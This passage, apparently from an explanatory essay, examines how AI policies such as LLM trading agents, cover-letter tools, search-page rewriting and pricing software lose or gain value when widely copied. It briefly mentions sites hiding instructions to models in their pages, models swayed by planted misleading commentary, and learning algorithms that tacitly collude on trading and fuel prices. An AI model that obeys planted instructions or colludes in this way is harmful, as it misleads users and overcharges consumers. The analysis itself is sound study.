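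The number of cities matters more than the number of drivers. Liu and colleagues note that standard statistical tests are unreliable when a trial has few clusters (here, cities) at each share. They propose shuffling the shares among the clusters and checking how unusual the real result is. With two cities at 10% and two at 90%, there are only six ways to assign the shares, so even the most extreme result would have a one in six chance of occurring if the share made no difference. With three cities at each share, that chance is one in 20, and with 20 at each it is too small to be a practical limit. A developer with thousands of users in four cities would still have very weak evidence about the effect of adoption.

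### What publication dates can show

Publication is the closest thing finance has to such a trial, because it changes how many people know about a signal. But journals don't choose at random which signals to publish or when, so the effects of luck and cheaper trading can be mistaken for effects of publication. Crépon and colleagues criticise earlier studies of job programs on similar grounds: even when individuals were randomly chosen to get help, the number of people helped in each labor market was not random, so comparisons between markets could be biased.

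Even McLean and Pontiff's comparison within the same month cannot remove differences between the predictors that journals had already published and those they had not. It also has no clean equivalent of the areas with a 0% share, because copying published signals can affect unpublished ones. Publication dates also do not determine the adoption share. One paper might attract $10 billion and another nothing, but the return data would show only that both had been published.

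A randomized test of publication would start with, say, 200 unpublished predictors. Researchers would publish 100 chosen by lot and keep the rest secret. Luck in the original data and cheaper trading would then affect both groups about equally. If each predictor's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 350 basis points and the predictors are uncorrelated, five years of data would estimate the difference in average monthly returns between the groups with a standard error of about 6 basis points. That is just precise enough to detect a loss of 15 basis points a month, about the size of the extra decline that McLean and Pontiff found after publication. To learn how the loss depends on adoption, the researchers would also have to measure how much money followed each predictor.

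AI developers could do something like this more easily than journals, because they control who gets a model and when. A company could release a model region by region in random order and raise the share of people with access in each region in steps. Regions still waiting for the model would show what would have happened without it, as long as people there didn't compete with its users elsewhere. The company would have to make this comparison before every region has the model.

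## Language models as traders: decay and correlated decisions

OpenAI did not randomize access to ChatGPT when it released it to the public in November 2022, so there is no randomized trial of how its wide use affected trading returns. Researchers can only compare returns before and after the release, and other things that changed at the same time could also explain any difference. Comparisons around journal publication dates have the same problem.

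### A news strategy whose returns fell

The best-known comparison comes from Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023; figures here are from the October 2025 version). They collected about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US stocks from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked GPT-4 whether each was good or bad for the company's share price. The training data for the version of GPT-4 they used ended in September 2021, so it should not have included the price movements that followed the headlines.

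About four in five headlines appeared outside trading hours. For these, the strategy bought companies with good news when the market next opened, sold short those with bad news, and closed every position at the end of the day. Much of the reaction had already happened by the opening, when shares with good news averaged 1.27% above the previous close and shares with bad news 1.79% below it. Prices then drifted further in the same direction, and the strategy earned 34 basis points a day before costs, with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.97. The drift was much stronger in small companies, which suggests that it lasted because few investors traded quickly on their news.

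The Sharpe ratio fell in every period. The standard errors in the table are rough estimates based on the length of each period, assuming that daily returns are independent.

| Period | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain the fall with a model in which the share price is a weighted average of investors' estimates. When slower investors start using a good language model, the price right after the news moves closer to the language model's estimate, leaving less drift to trade on. The timing seems to fit, since monthly visits to ChatGPT rose from about 152 million in November 2022 to more than 1.5 billion at the end of 2023. They call this evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

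The timing fits less well. More than half of the fall, 2.86 of 5.32 points, came between late 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the public's use of ChatGPT could not account for this early fall. Some professional investors were already using earlier models, which could account for some of it. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite a study that found asset managers' use of generative AI rose sharply in 2022.

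The figures are also noisy. The total fall is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The part that ChatGPT could have caused, the drop from 3.68 to 1.22, is about 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

Most importantly, there is no control group, because every stock in the sample was exposed to the new models at the same time, along with everything else that changed in those years. Meng and Chen outline a better test, which would compare funds that already traded on text before a model's release with funds that did not. Another would compare types of headlines. GPT-4 predicted the drift after news of insiders' share trades much better than GPT-3.5 did, but had almost no advantage on dividend news. If investors' use of the newer model caused the later fall in returns, returns from trading on insider news should have fallen more than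 returns from trading on dividend news.

Leaked knowledge could also cause a decline. If GPT-4 had seen some text from after September 2021, its early forecasts would have looked too good and its later ones worse, even if nobody copied the strategy. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked this by comparing the two models over time. GPT-4 did better in the later part of the sample, where leaked knowledge should have helped it least.

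It is unclear how many investors could have earned these returns in the first place. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the paper, Winston Dou objected that the strategy replaces its portfolio every day and sometimes holds only a few stocks on each side. In the 2025 version, the strategy gained about 700% over the whole period before trading costs. With costs of 10 basis points for each purchase and later sale, it gained a little over 100%. With costs of 20 basis points it lost money, so investors who paid that much had no gain for copying to remove.

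Dou, who also studies AI traders that learn to collude, questioned the explanation as well. If the investors who understand news fastest trade slowly to protect their shared profits, better language models would not necessarily make prices more accurate. Much of the drift would then remain even if the models were widely used.

### Trading records that look like decay

Many other studies let a language model trade through years that its training data cover, so the model may remember which companies did well. Its returns look excellent up to the end of its training data and collapse afterwards. Because developers release a model only after training it, the collapse comes at about the time many people start using it. Researchers could easily mistake the collapse for alpha decay, even though it would also happen if only one person used the model, in secret.

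This is a form of overfitting in which a model does well on past data because it remembers the data, rather than by luck. Sury describes a 2025 paper, *Profit Mirage*, in which the best trading agents lost at least half of their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended. *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, by harbourfrontquant, quotes a May 2026 paper by Ye, Han and colleagues, *The Alpha Illusion*, which concludes more broadly that the published evidence on language-model traders cannot yet separate skill at prediction from the effects of leaked knowledge, omitted trading costs and noise in short tests.

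*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies and found none that fully documented what its model could have remembered, how its assets were chosen, or what trading would have cost. One study chose its agent's risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test itself. Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Xu and colleagues selected the 18 studies by hand and judged only what the studies reported, so the review shows that the evidence is weak, not that the returns were false.

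Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a benchmark to avoid leaked knowledge and tested six models on it in 91 runs. None of the runs had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to common investing styles accounted for a median of 78% of the return. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a small alpha could have gone unnoticed. But the agents did no better than random stocks from the same sectors, and they earned as much without news headlines as with them.

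Copying can only explain an agent's shrinking profits if the agent had an alpha to lose.

### Where the 18-month half-life comes from

Meng and Chen describe a fall in the half-life of a trading signal from 58 months to 18, which is the most quotable figure for how AI has changed alpha decay. Their calibration table shows that the 18 months is one of the inputs to their model, although it looks like a result.

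The paper calculates the half-life as ln 2 / (θ + δ), where θ is the natural decay rate and δ is the extra decay due to AI. Without AI, a θ of 0.012 a month gives a half-life of 57.8 months, or 4.8 years, slightly below the "5–7 years" the paper gives for the period before AI. A half-life of 18 months requires θ + δ to be 0.0385, so δ must be 0.0265.

In the theory, δ depends on how AI traders behave:

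δ = N × φ × ρ × a / λ

Here N is the number of institutions, φ the share that use AI, ρ the similarity of their signals, a how aggressively they trade, and λ the price impact. Calculating δ this way requires a value for each. The calibration table gives 0.7 for φ and 0.6 for ρ, but nothing for a or λ. Meng and Chen instead derive δ from the 18-month half-life that the table lists as observed for recent strategies. A half-life of 30 months would have given a δ of 0.011 with the same share of AI users. The model therefore cannot confirm that the half-life is 18 months, or that AI shortened it.

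The value for φ is not well established either. Meng and Chen use 0.7 for today's share of institutions that use AI to find signals. They also use 0.7 for the share of AI and algorithmic trading in 2010, although elsewhere in the paper they put AI adoption below 0.2 from about 2000 to 2012.

For the half-life before AI, they cite McLean and Pontiff, who mainly report average declines over three periods. Those averages can give a half-life close to 58 months. If returns had started halving every 58 months at publication, they would have averaged about 45% of their original level over the next 156 months, and McLean and Pontiff found 42% to 45%. But the path of the decline doesn't fit a 58-month half-life. The table compares how far returns were below their original level, in basis points a month.

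| Time after publication | Measured | With a half-life of 58 months |
|---|---|---|
| Third year | 41 | 18 |
| Fourth year | 43 | 23 |
| Fifth year | 20 | 28 |
| Later years | 34 | 41 |

The half-life of 5 to 7 years is an interpretation of McLean and Pontiff's data, and their results do not clearly support it. The measured returns fell sooner and then seem to have levelled off, although the yearly figures are noisy. A half-life describes decay towards zero, but on this evidence the average predictor kept about 40% of its return.

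The rest of the evidence in the paper is mostly simulated. Meng and Chen report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but these are artificial portfolios that they generated to resemble real filings in some respects. The simulated funds' alpha falls because Meng and Chen set it to fall. They did count AI-related words in real company filings and found more than 50 times as many in 2024 as in 2013, but this measures what institutions write about and is weak evidence of how they trade. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between AI and signal decay.

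### Ten forecasters that count as one or two

One quantity in their formula, the similarity of AI traders' signals, is something that researchers can measure by giving several models the same task.

Suppose n forecasters each make errors with variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, it would be v / n. The group is therefore as accurate as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose size is

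n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of independent forecasters. Even a modest correlation limits it severely.

| Correlation of errors | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number of forecasters never exceeds 1 / r, however many join. At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand forecasters are equivalent to about 1.43 independent ones, barely more than the 1.37 for ten.

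In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a quiz question was correct. The copies had a correlation of 0.70 and together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 with 5, 20 or 40 copies. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

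Different models agreed less than copies of the same model did. The average correlation across four model families was 0.40, so ten such forecasters would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. In another test, giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times as large. This is good evidence that the training causes some of the similarity. The size of the effect in real markets is uncertain, because the quiz questions concern common misconceptions, which models may share more than they share errors about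 next year's profits. The copies also had no private information, and traders who gave their agents different data would presumably get more varied forecasts.

The effective number counts shared mistakes, while alpha decay depends on shared trades. Two models that are always right have no errors to correlate, yet they place the same orders and use up the same gain. The cost of this follows the same arithmetic. Earlier, two traders with identical orders of size x paid 4kx² in price impact, and two with unrelated orders paid 2kx². For n traders whose orders have a correlation of r, the average cost is

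n × (1 + (n − 1)r) × kx²

Ten traders whose trades are uncorrelated pay 10kx² in total. At a correlation of 0.7 they pay 73kx², or 7.3 times as much each. The cost is the same whether the traders agree because they share a bias or because they have all understood the news correctly. A more accurate model could therefore lose its alpha faster than a less accurate one with the same number of users.

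### When capable models agree

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, try to separate these two kinds of agreement. They treat each trade as the sum of a corrective part, proportional to the gap between a share's fair value and its price, and a remainder. Shared corrective trades close the gap. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out across many traders, but if they are correlated, some of their effect on the price persists however many traders there are.

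The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the size of the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the corrective part, and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between each pair of models. The correlation was higher for pairs that scored better on general tests of ability. Ability and having the same maker together explained 47% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test, but having the same maker did not significantly raise the correlation.

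The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010. The ratio of these variances implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging a very large group would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent models.

The link to ability is less certain than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can shift six data points at once. A regression that treats the pairs as independent will overstate its precision, so the reported p-values of about 0.001 are probably too small.

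The remainder also includes some reasonable responses. A sensible trader might respond to a price trend or an analyst's opinion, and capable models may respond similarly because they read the scenario correctly. Weaker models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with everyone else. The pattern could therefore partly show that capable models are more consistent, which is less worrying than a growing set of shared biases.

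Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for one stock, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders used a language model and the rest bought and sold at random. As the proportion of model traders rose, the price stayed closer to fair value. When all the traders used a model, the average gap between price and fair value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The gap was smallest with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively, and largest with the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet had the highest ability scores of the three models tested.

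Some improvement was almost inevitable, because every model received an estimate of the fair value and the random traders ignored it. But the result shows how copying can help a market while hurting the traders. As prices move closer to fair value, traders can earn less by correcting them.

The outcome reversed when all the models read the same misleading commentary. In every round, each trader saw eight comments claiming that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. In markets with only model traders, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Between 42% and 68% of orders moved the price towards fair value, compared with all of them when the commentary was mixed.

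This test was harsh because the comments told the models what to do, all the model traders in a given market used the same model, and nobody in the market was free to ignore the comments and buy the underpriced shares. In a real market, an investor who did so could make a large profit. Shared mistakes thus create alpha for outsiders, unlike shared insight, which uses it up. It is less clear whether enough outsiders would remain. Dou expects traders to choose the most powerful model and the most informative public data, so they would all act on the same signals and make the same errors.

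Models can also make a crash worse when the information they receive is accurate. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a crash about as large as the one that briefly hit US markets in May 2010. Without language models, the price fell by 9.2%. When they added 400 agents based on a model that tends to sell when prices fall, it fell by 17.3%, with no attacker and no false news. The mechanism resembles the forced selling of August 2007, except that no lender made the agents sell. Hard limits on losses, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, removed the extra fall. The figure of 400 agents doesn't carry over to real markets, because the effect depends on how much the agents hold compared with everyone else and on how quickly buyers return.

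### Agents that trade real money

The most detailed record of real use comes from a company that runs trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded their owners' cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and chose among 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly to speculate. Owners could adjust settings such as risk tolerance and write their own instructions.

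On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Portfolios also became more alike. Of the tokens held by either account in an average pair, the share held by both rose from 30% to 47%. The median account ended with about half of its starting value, and only 16% of accounts made a profit. Fees of 2.3% on every trade must have caused part of these losses.

Some of this similarity arose because the platform periodically eliminated the weakest token, and accounts choosing from a shrinking list will overlap more even if they choose at random. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, but that is a low threshold because the accounts made about 300,000 trades and other transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes. The rush into one token is harder to explain as chance. But without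 a comparison group of human traders or other models, we cannot tell how much of the rush was due to the shared model.

The company's later platform gives clearer evidence of one cause of crowding. From June to August 2026, several hundred agents traded crypto contracts there, mostly with pretend money at real prices. Their screen listed only the three biggest recent gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. Agents chose the third-ranked gainer, which was listed, 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not, although assets in the two positions were in much the same condition. Being on the list therefore attracted trades by itself. Replacing one model with ten different ones would not remove this cause of crowding if all ten read the same list.

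Neither group of agents could predict which way prices would move. On the later platform, agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for similar human-run accounts on the same exchange. The agents had no measurable alpha that could decay, but they could still lose money at the same time, as could Khandani and Lo's hypothetical funds, which all trade on odd and even identification numbers.

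The evidence from the stock market is only indirect so far. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) mentions a study of companies whose disclosures are hard to read, which found that orders became more one-sided after ChatGPT launched. More investors were buying at the same time or selling at the same time, as one would expect if they relied on the same models. This is another before-and-after comparison, with the same weaknesses as Lopez-Lira and Tang's.

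The use of AI agents for trading is growing quickly. Wang and Saxena report that in September 2026, AI agents were trading in more than 150,000 accounts at the US brokerage Robinhood. The figure does not show what share of traders use agents, and even many small accounts may have little effect on a large company's share price.

According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could set off a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about AI trading agents, including their "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". Neither the warning nor the questions are evidence that agents have already destabilised a market.

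Begin et al. and Ross et al. both suggest disclosing which model each trader uses. That would help regulators find copies of the same model, but it would miss similar behaviour by models from different companies, which Ross et al. found to be common among the more capable models. To detect that, regulators would have to compare the models' orders. Brokers that label orders placed by AI agents could supply the data, and the correlation between those orders would show how much the agents add to one another's price impact.

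## Which AI policies lose value when copied and which do not

Copying lowers the profits of trading agents but does no harm to a spelling corrector. This difference depends largely on whether one user gains at another's expense and whether other people change what they do because of the policy.

### Rivalry and response

A trading signal loses value when widely copied because the traders using it compete for the same mispricing, and rivals can learn to trade ahead of them. A spelling corrector keeps its value because its users don't compete for a limited gain, and rivals can't profit by anticipating its corrections.

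Some policies fall in between. A spam filter in one inbox doesn't make anyone else's less effective, but once most people use the same filter, spammers will write messages that get past it. An app that finds free parking spaces faces no such adaptation, but each driver who takes a space leaves fewer for the rest.

| | Nobody else responds | Others respond |
|---|---|---|
| Users do not compete | Spelling corrector | Spam filter |
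| Users compete | Parking app | Trading signal |

If both answers are no, copying should leave a policy's value unchanged. If either is yes, copying can raise or lower it. For example, if rivals respond by competing less fiercely, the policy becomes more profitable for everyone who has it. It also matters whose gain we count, because a policy can keep its value for its users while their customers pay more.

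### Job applications written with AI

Someone who uses a language model to improve a cover letter competes with everyone else who wants the job, and employers can respond by trusting letters less. When the practice spreads, applicants and employers lose different things. Suppose five skilled and five unskilled people apply for one job. The skilled applicants write letters tailored to the job, the unskilled ones send generic letters, and the employer picks at random among the tailored letters.

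| Unskilled applicants using AI | Each AI user's chance of the job | Each skilled applicant's chance | Chance that the employer hires someone skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The AI users' chances shrink because more applicants are now serious competitors for the one job. The employer loses because it can no longer use the letters to tell skilled applicants from unskilled ones. Applicants can lose their advantage even when the letters remain just as informative. If AI improved all ten letters equally, the skilled applicants' letters would still be the best, so the employer would lose nothing and no applicant would gain.

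Economists call such a letter a signal. It is informative because it takes effort to write, and able workers find that effort more worthwhile. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether language models had weakened this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They had records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 18, all the applications from before ChatGPT's release and a sample of later ones. Most of the score depended on how closely the application addressed the job post.

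Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. From late March 2024 on, the same increase in score was worth only $14.85. A higher score had also predicted that a worker, once hired, would finish the job with a five-star rating, but in the later period it no longer did. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers can't see that time and can no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

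Competition also increased, from an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, while employers filled about the same share of jobs. The average application was therefore 55% less likely to succeed, and would have been even if letters had stayed as informative as before. The study does not show how much of the increase in applications was due to AI.

To isolate the effect of the lost information, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters revealed nothing. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage once applicants competed mainly on price. Wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains from the market by 4%. Employers gained slightly, by less than 1%,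 because lower wages made up for hiring less able people.

The simulation is more extreme than what had happened by 2024, when a well-tailored application still had more than half of its earlier value. It also leaves out all the other effects of language models, such as on how quickly people can write code.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a feature launch on the same website (figures here are from the November 2026 version of the paper). On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that writes a letter for a given job. Employers could not see who had the button or who had used it. The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, and compared workers with and without access before and after the launch.

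Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic improved the most, which narrowed the gap between good and poor letter writers. Access also seemed to make employers 5.2% more likely to contact a worker, but this result did not hold up in further checks. Even a reliable figure would not measure the first user's gain from such a tool, because workers with access submitted 85% of all bids and so competed mostly against others who had it.

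The evidence that employers responded is stronger. After the launch, the link between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted its writer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others, so workers who wrote their own letters also lost part of the benefit of tailoring, much as job seekers without help did in the French trial. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring more than newcomers did. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with being contacted strengthened by 22%.

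Some of this may have had other causes. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, and workers may have used ChatGPT for letters that the study counts as unassisted. If so, employers may have discounted those letters because AI had written them too.

Cui and colleagues found no clear change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because the data cover only the first five months after the launch and letters still carried some information. The two studies also use data from the same website and partly overlapping periods, so their agreement that the signal weakened is less convincing than two independent findings would be.

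Other job markets may suffer more. Freelancer.com shows employers each worker's past reviews, which partly replaced the information that cover letters used to carry, but a school leaver applying for a first job has no such record.

The tool didn't make all its users equal either. Most workers sent the AI's draft within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them, so editing did not necessarily cause the difference. But effort that AI cannot copy plausibly keeps some of its value.

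### Web pages written for AI search

AI search engines answer questions and cite the web pages they used. Site owners want to be cited first, so some rewrite their pages to appeal to the language model. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested this rewriting while varying how many competing pages used it.

Their benchmark has about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six areas, including retail products, video games and news. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini both rewrote the pages and acted as the search engine. The researchers measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite.

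Rewriting rarely helped even when only one page used it. Of 54 combinations of method and subject area, three produced a statistically reliable gain. The most successful method added a short summary to the top of the page, which moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places. About 26% of them rose, 13% fell and 61% stayed where they were. Moving a page to the front of the list the model reads raised it by 2.77 places. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was the search engine, no rewriting method reliably helped.

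In a further test of the two best methods, on retail products and video games, the number of pages adopting them rose from one to all ten. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero when every page had adopted.

It had to end near zero, because one page can rise in a ranking only if another falls. If ten pages share ten places, the average change across all ten is zero whatever the method. The path to zero is more interesting, and a simple model can reproduce its general shape. Suppose a rewritten page overtakes each original page above it with probability p, and rewritten pages keep their order relative to one another. With m adopters among ten pages, an average adopter has (10 − m)/2 original pages above it, so

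gain per adopter = p × (10 − m) / 2

loss per non-adopter = p × m / 2

Setting p to 0.08 matches the measured gain of 0.36 places for a single retail page. The other values come from the model.

| Adopters out of ten | Change for an adopter | Change for a non-adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 9 | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | |

The average gain disappears, but the incentive to adopt stays the same. The last page to hold out is 0.36 places below where it started, and adopting returns it to its starting position, a gain equal to the first adopter's. If rewriting takes any money or effort, all ten sites end up worse off than if none had rewritten. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier work by Fredrik Nestaas and colleagues that found a similar prisoner's dilemma among sites that hide instructions to the model in their pages.

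This is the clearest measurement of rivalry among the cases here, because the benchmark kept the search engine fixed. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about how a search engine would respond. A real search company could train its model to ignore rewritten pages, and then even a single adopter would gain nothing. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether readers benefit. If all ten pages become clearer, the answers may improve even if the ranking stays the same.

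Both models in the benchmark date from 2024. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that newer methods, which learn what to change in a page, sometimes achieve substantial gains. Most tests of these methods use a fixed set of competing documents. A better method would raise p and so reward early adopters more, but ten pages would still be competing for the same ten places.

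### Pricing software at petrol stations

Copying can also raise a policy's value to its users. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied software that sets fuel prices automatically, which became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Where two or three stations competed locally, margins increased only if all of them adopted the software.

No public list shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four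 weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it already expects higher profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, which makes adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The estimate would be too high, though, if head offices that did this also changed something else that raised margins.

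On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Stations without a local competitor saw no measurable gain, though software that merely predicted demand better should have helped them too.

The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors estimated that margins rose by 9% on average, and by 28% in markets with two stations where both adopted. Margins did not change when only one adopted.

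A small example shows why both stations may need the software. Suppose each sells 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre and earns €100 an hour. If one station cuts its price by 2 cents, it sells 1,600 litres an hour and earns €128 an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earn €80 an hour.

| Time until the rival matches the cut | Profit over a ten-hour day |
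|---|---|
| No price cut | €1,000 |
| 5 hours | €1,040 |
| 1 hour | €848 |
| 5 minutes | €804 |

A price cut is profitable only if the rival is slow to react. If only one of two petrol stations has software that matches price cuts within minutes, it can still profit by undercutting the other, so competition continues. If both have it, neither gains from a cut, and they can keep prices higher without discussing them.

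Some evidence supports this mechanism. Where all local stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Responding quickly to cuts could be how the software protects high margins, although we can't tell from prices alone what the programs had learned or what their designers intended.

Drivers pay for the stations' higher margins, and they can do little about it when every nearby station charges more. Wide use of the software would look like a success if only the adopters' profits were counted.

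The data do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov point out that this matters to regulators. Different programs might each learn that price cuts are unprofitable, while a single program that pools its customers' data could coordinate their prices directly. Restricting data pooling would address only the direct coordination.

### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

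Traders could also gain by competing less. In the earlier model of a signal worth 60 basis points, two competing traders each invest $200 million and earn $400,000 a month. If both invested only $150 million, each would earn $450,000. But one of them could then increase its investment to $225 million and earn about $506,000, leaving the other with about $338,000.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading algorithms can learn to keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent. They modeled a market and ran simulations in which the informed traders were reinforcement-learning programs. According to Fair Observer's account of the research, the algorithms can keep profits high either by punishing deviations or because they share the same learning biases.

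Punishment works only if traders care about the future. Dou and colleagues describe each trader as choosing an order x to maximise

V(s) = expected profit now + ρ × expected V(s′)

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and ρ is the value today of a dollar in the next period. In the two-trader example, suppose that after any oversized position, the other trader goes back to $200 million for good. The one that broke ranks gains about $56,000 once and then loses $50,000 in every later month. Holding back is the better choice if ρ is at least 0.53.

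Extra copies make this restraint harder to sustain. Nine traders who all held back would make $100,000 a month each, compared with $36,000 if they competed. But one that stopped holding back would make about $278,000 that month, so ρ would have to be at least 0.74. The traders also have to notice when one of them has stopped holding back. They see the price but not one another's orders, which is why researchers call this a price-trigger strategy. If other people's random trades move the price a lot, an oversized order is hard to detect.

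A shared learning bias can have the same result without any punishment. Suppose an algorithm tries a large position a few times, loses money through bad luck, and then rarely tries it again, so it never corrects its low estimate of what large positions earn. If every algorithm learns this way, they all trade too cautiously, which leaves more profit for each.

This works only while the traders are similar. An outsider with a different learning method might test the large position properly, discover that it earns $506,000, and take much of the cautious trader's profit. Copies of one program are therefore well placed to keep such profits.

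The result depends on several assumptions. In a workshop discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) lists Q-learning, an endlessly repeated trading game, and a focus on how the algorithms behave once learning has settled. Q-learning estimates how much each action will earn in each situation and updates those estimates after every trial. Simulated traders can practise until the estimates stop changing, but a real market may change first. If traders expected the game to end soon, the threat of later punishment would also deter them less.

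New competitors are another problem. In the two-trader example, a third trader who noticed the $450,000 profits would want to join, and the first two would have to share the profits or compete them away. Simulations show that algorithms can learn to hold back under some conditions, but not how often this happens in real markets or whether language models that trade on news would learn the same behaviour.

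Dou and colleagues find that the behaviour also makes prices less efficient. When informed traders hold back, prices reflect less of their information, so other investors trade at less accurate prices. This is the reverse of ordinary alpha decay, in which traders lose and prices usually become more accurate.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper rules out. The simulated profits are the same whatever we call them, but the label matters in law. Clark and Ershov note that competition authorities have usually looked for explicit communication between firms, which algorithms that learn separately do not need.

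### Reading mammograms

Breast cancer screening is among the AI policies most likely to keep their value when copied. When one hospital uses AI to find more cancers, it does not leave fewer for other hospitals to find, and tumours do not adapt to the software as more hospitals use it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system assigned each woman's images to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

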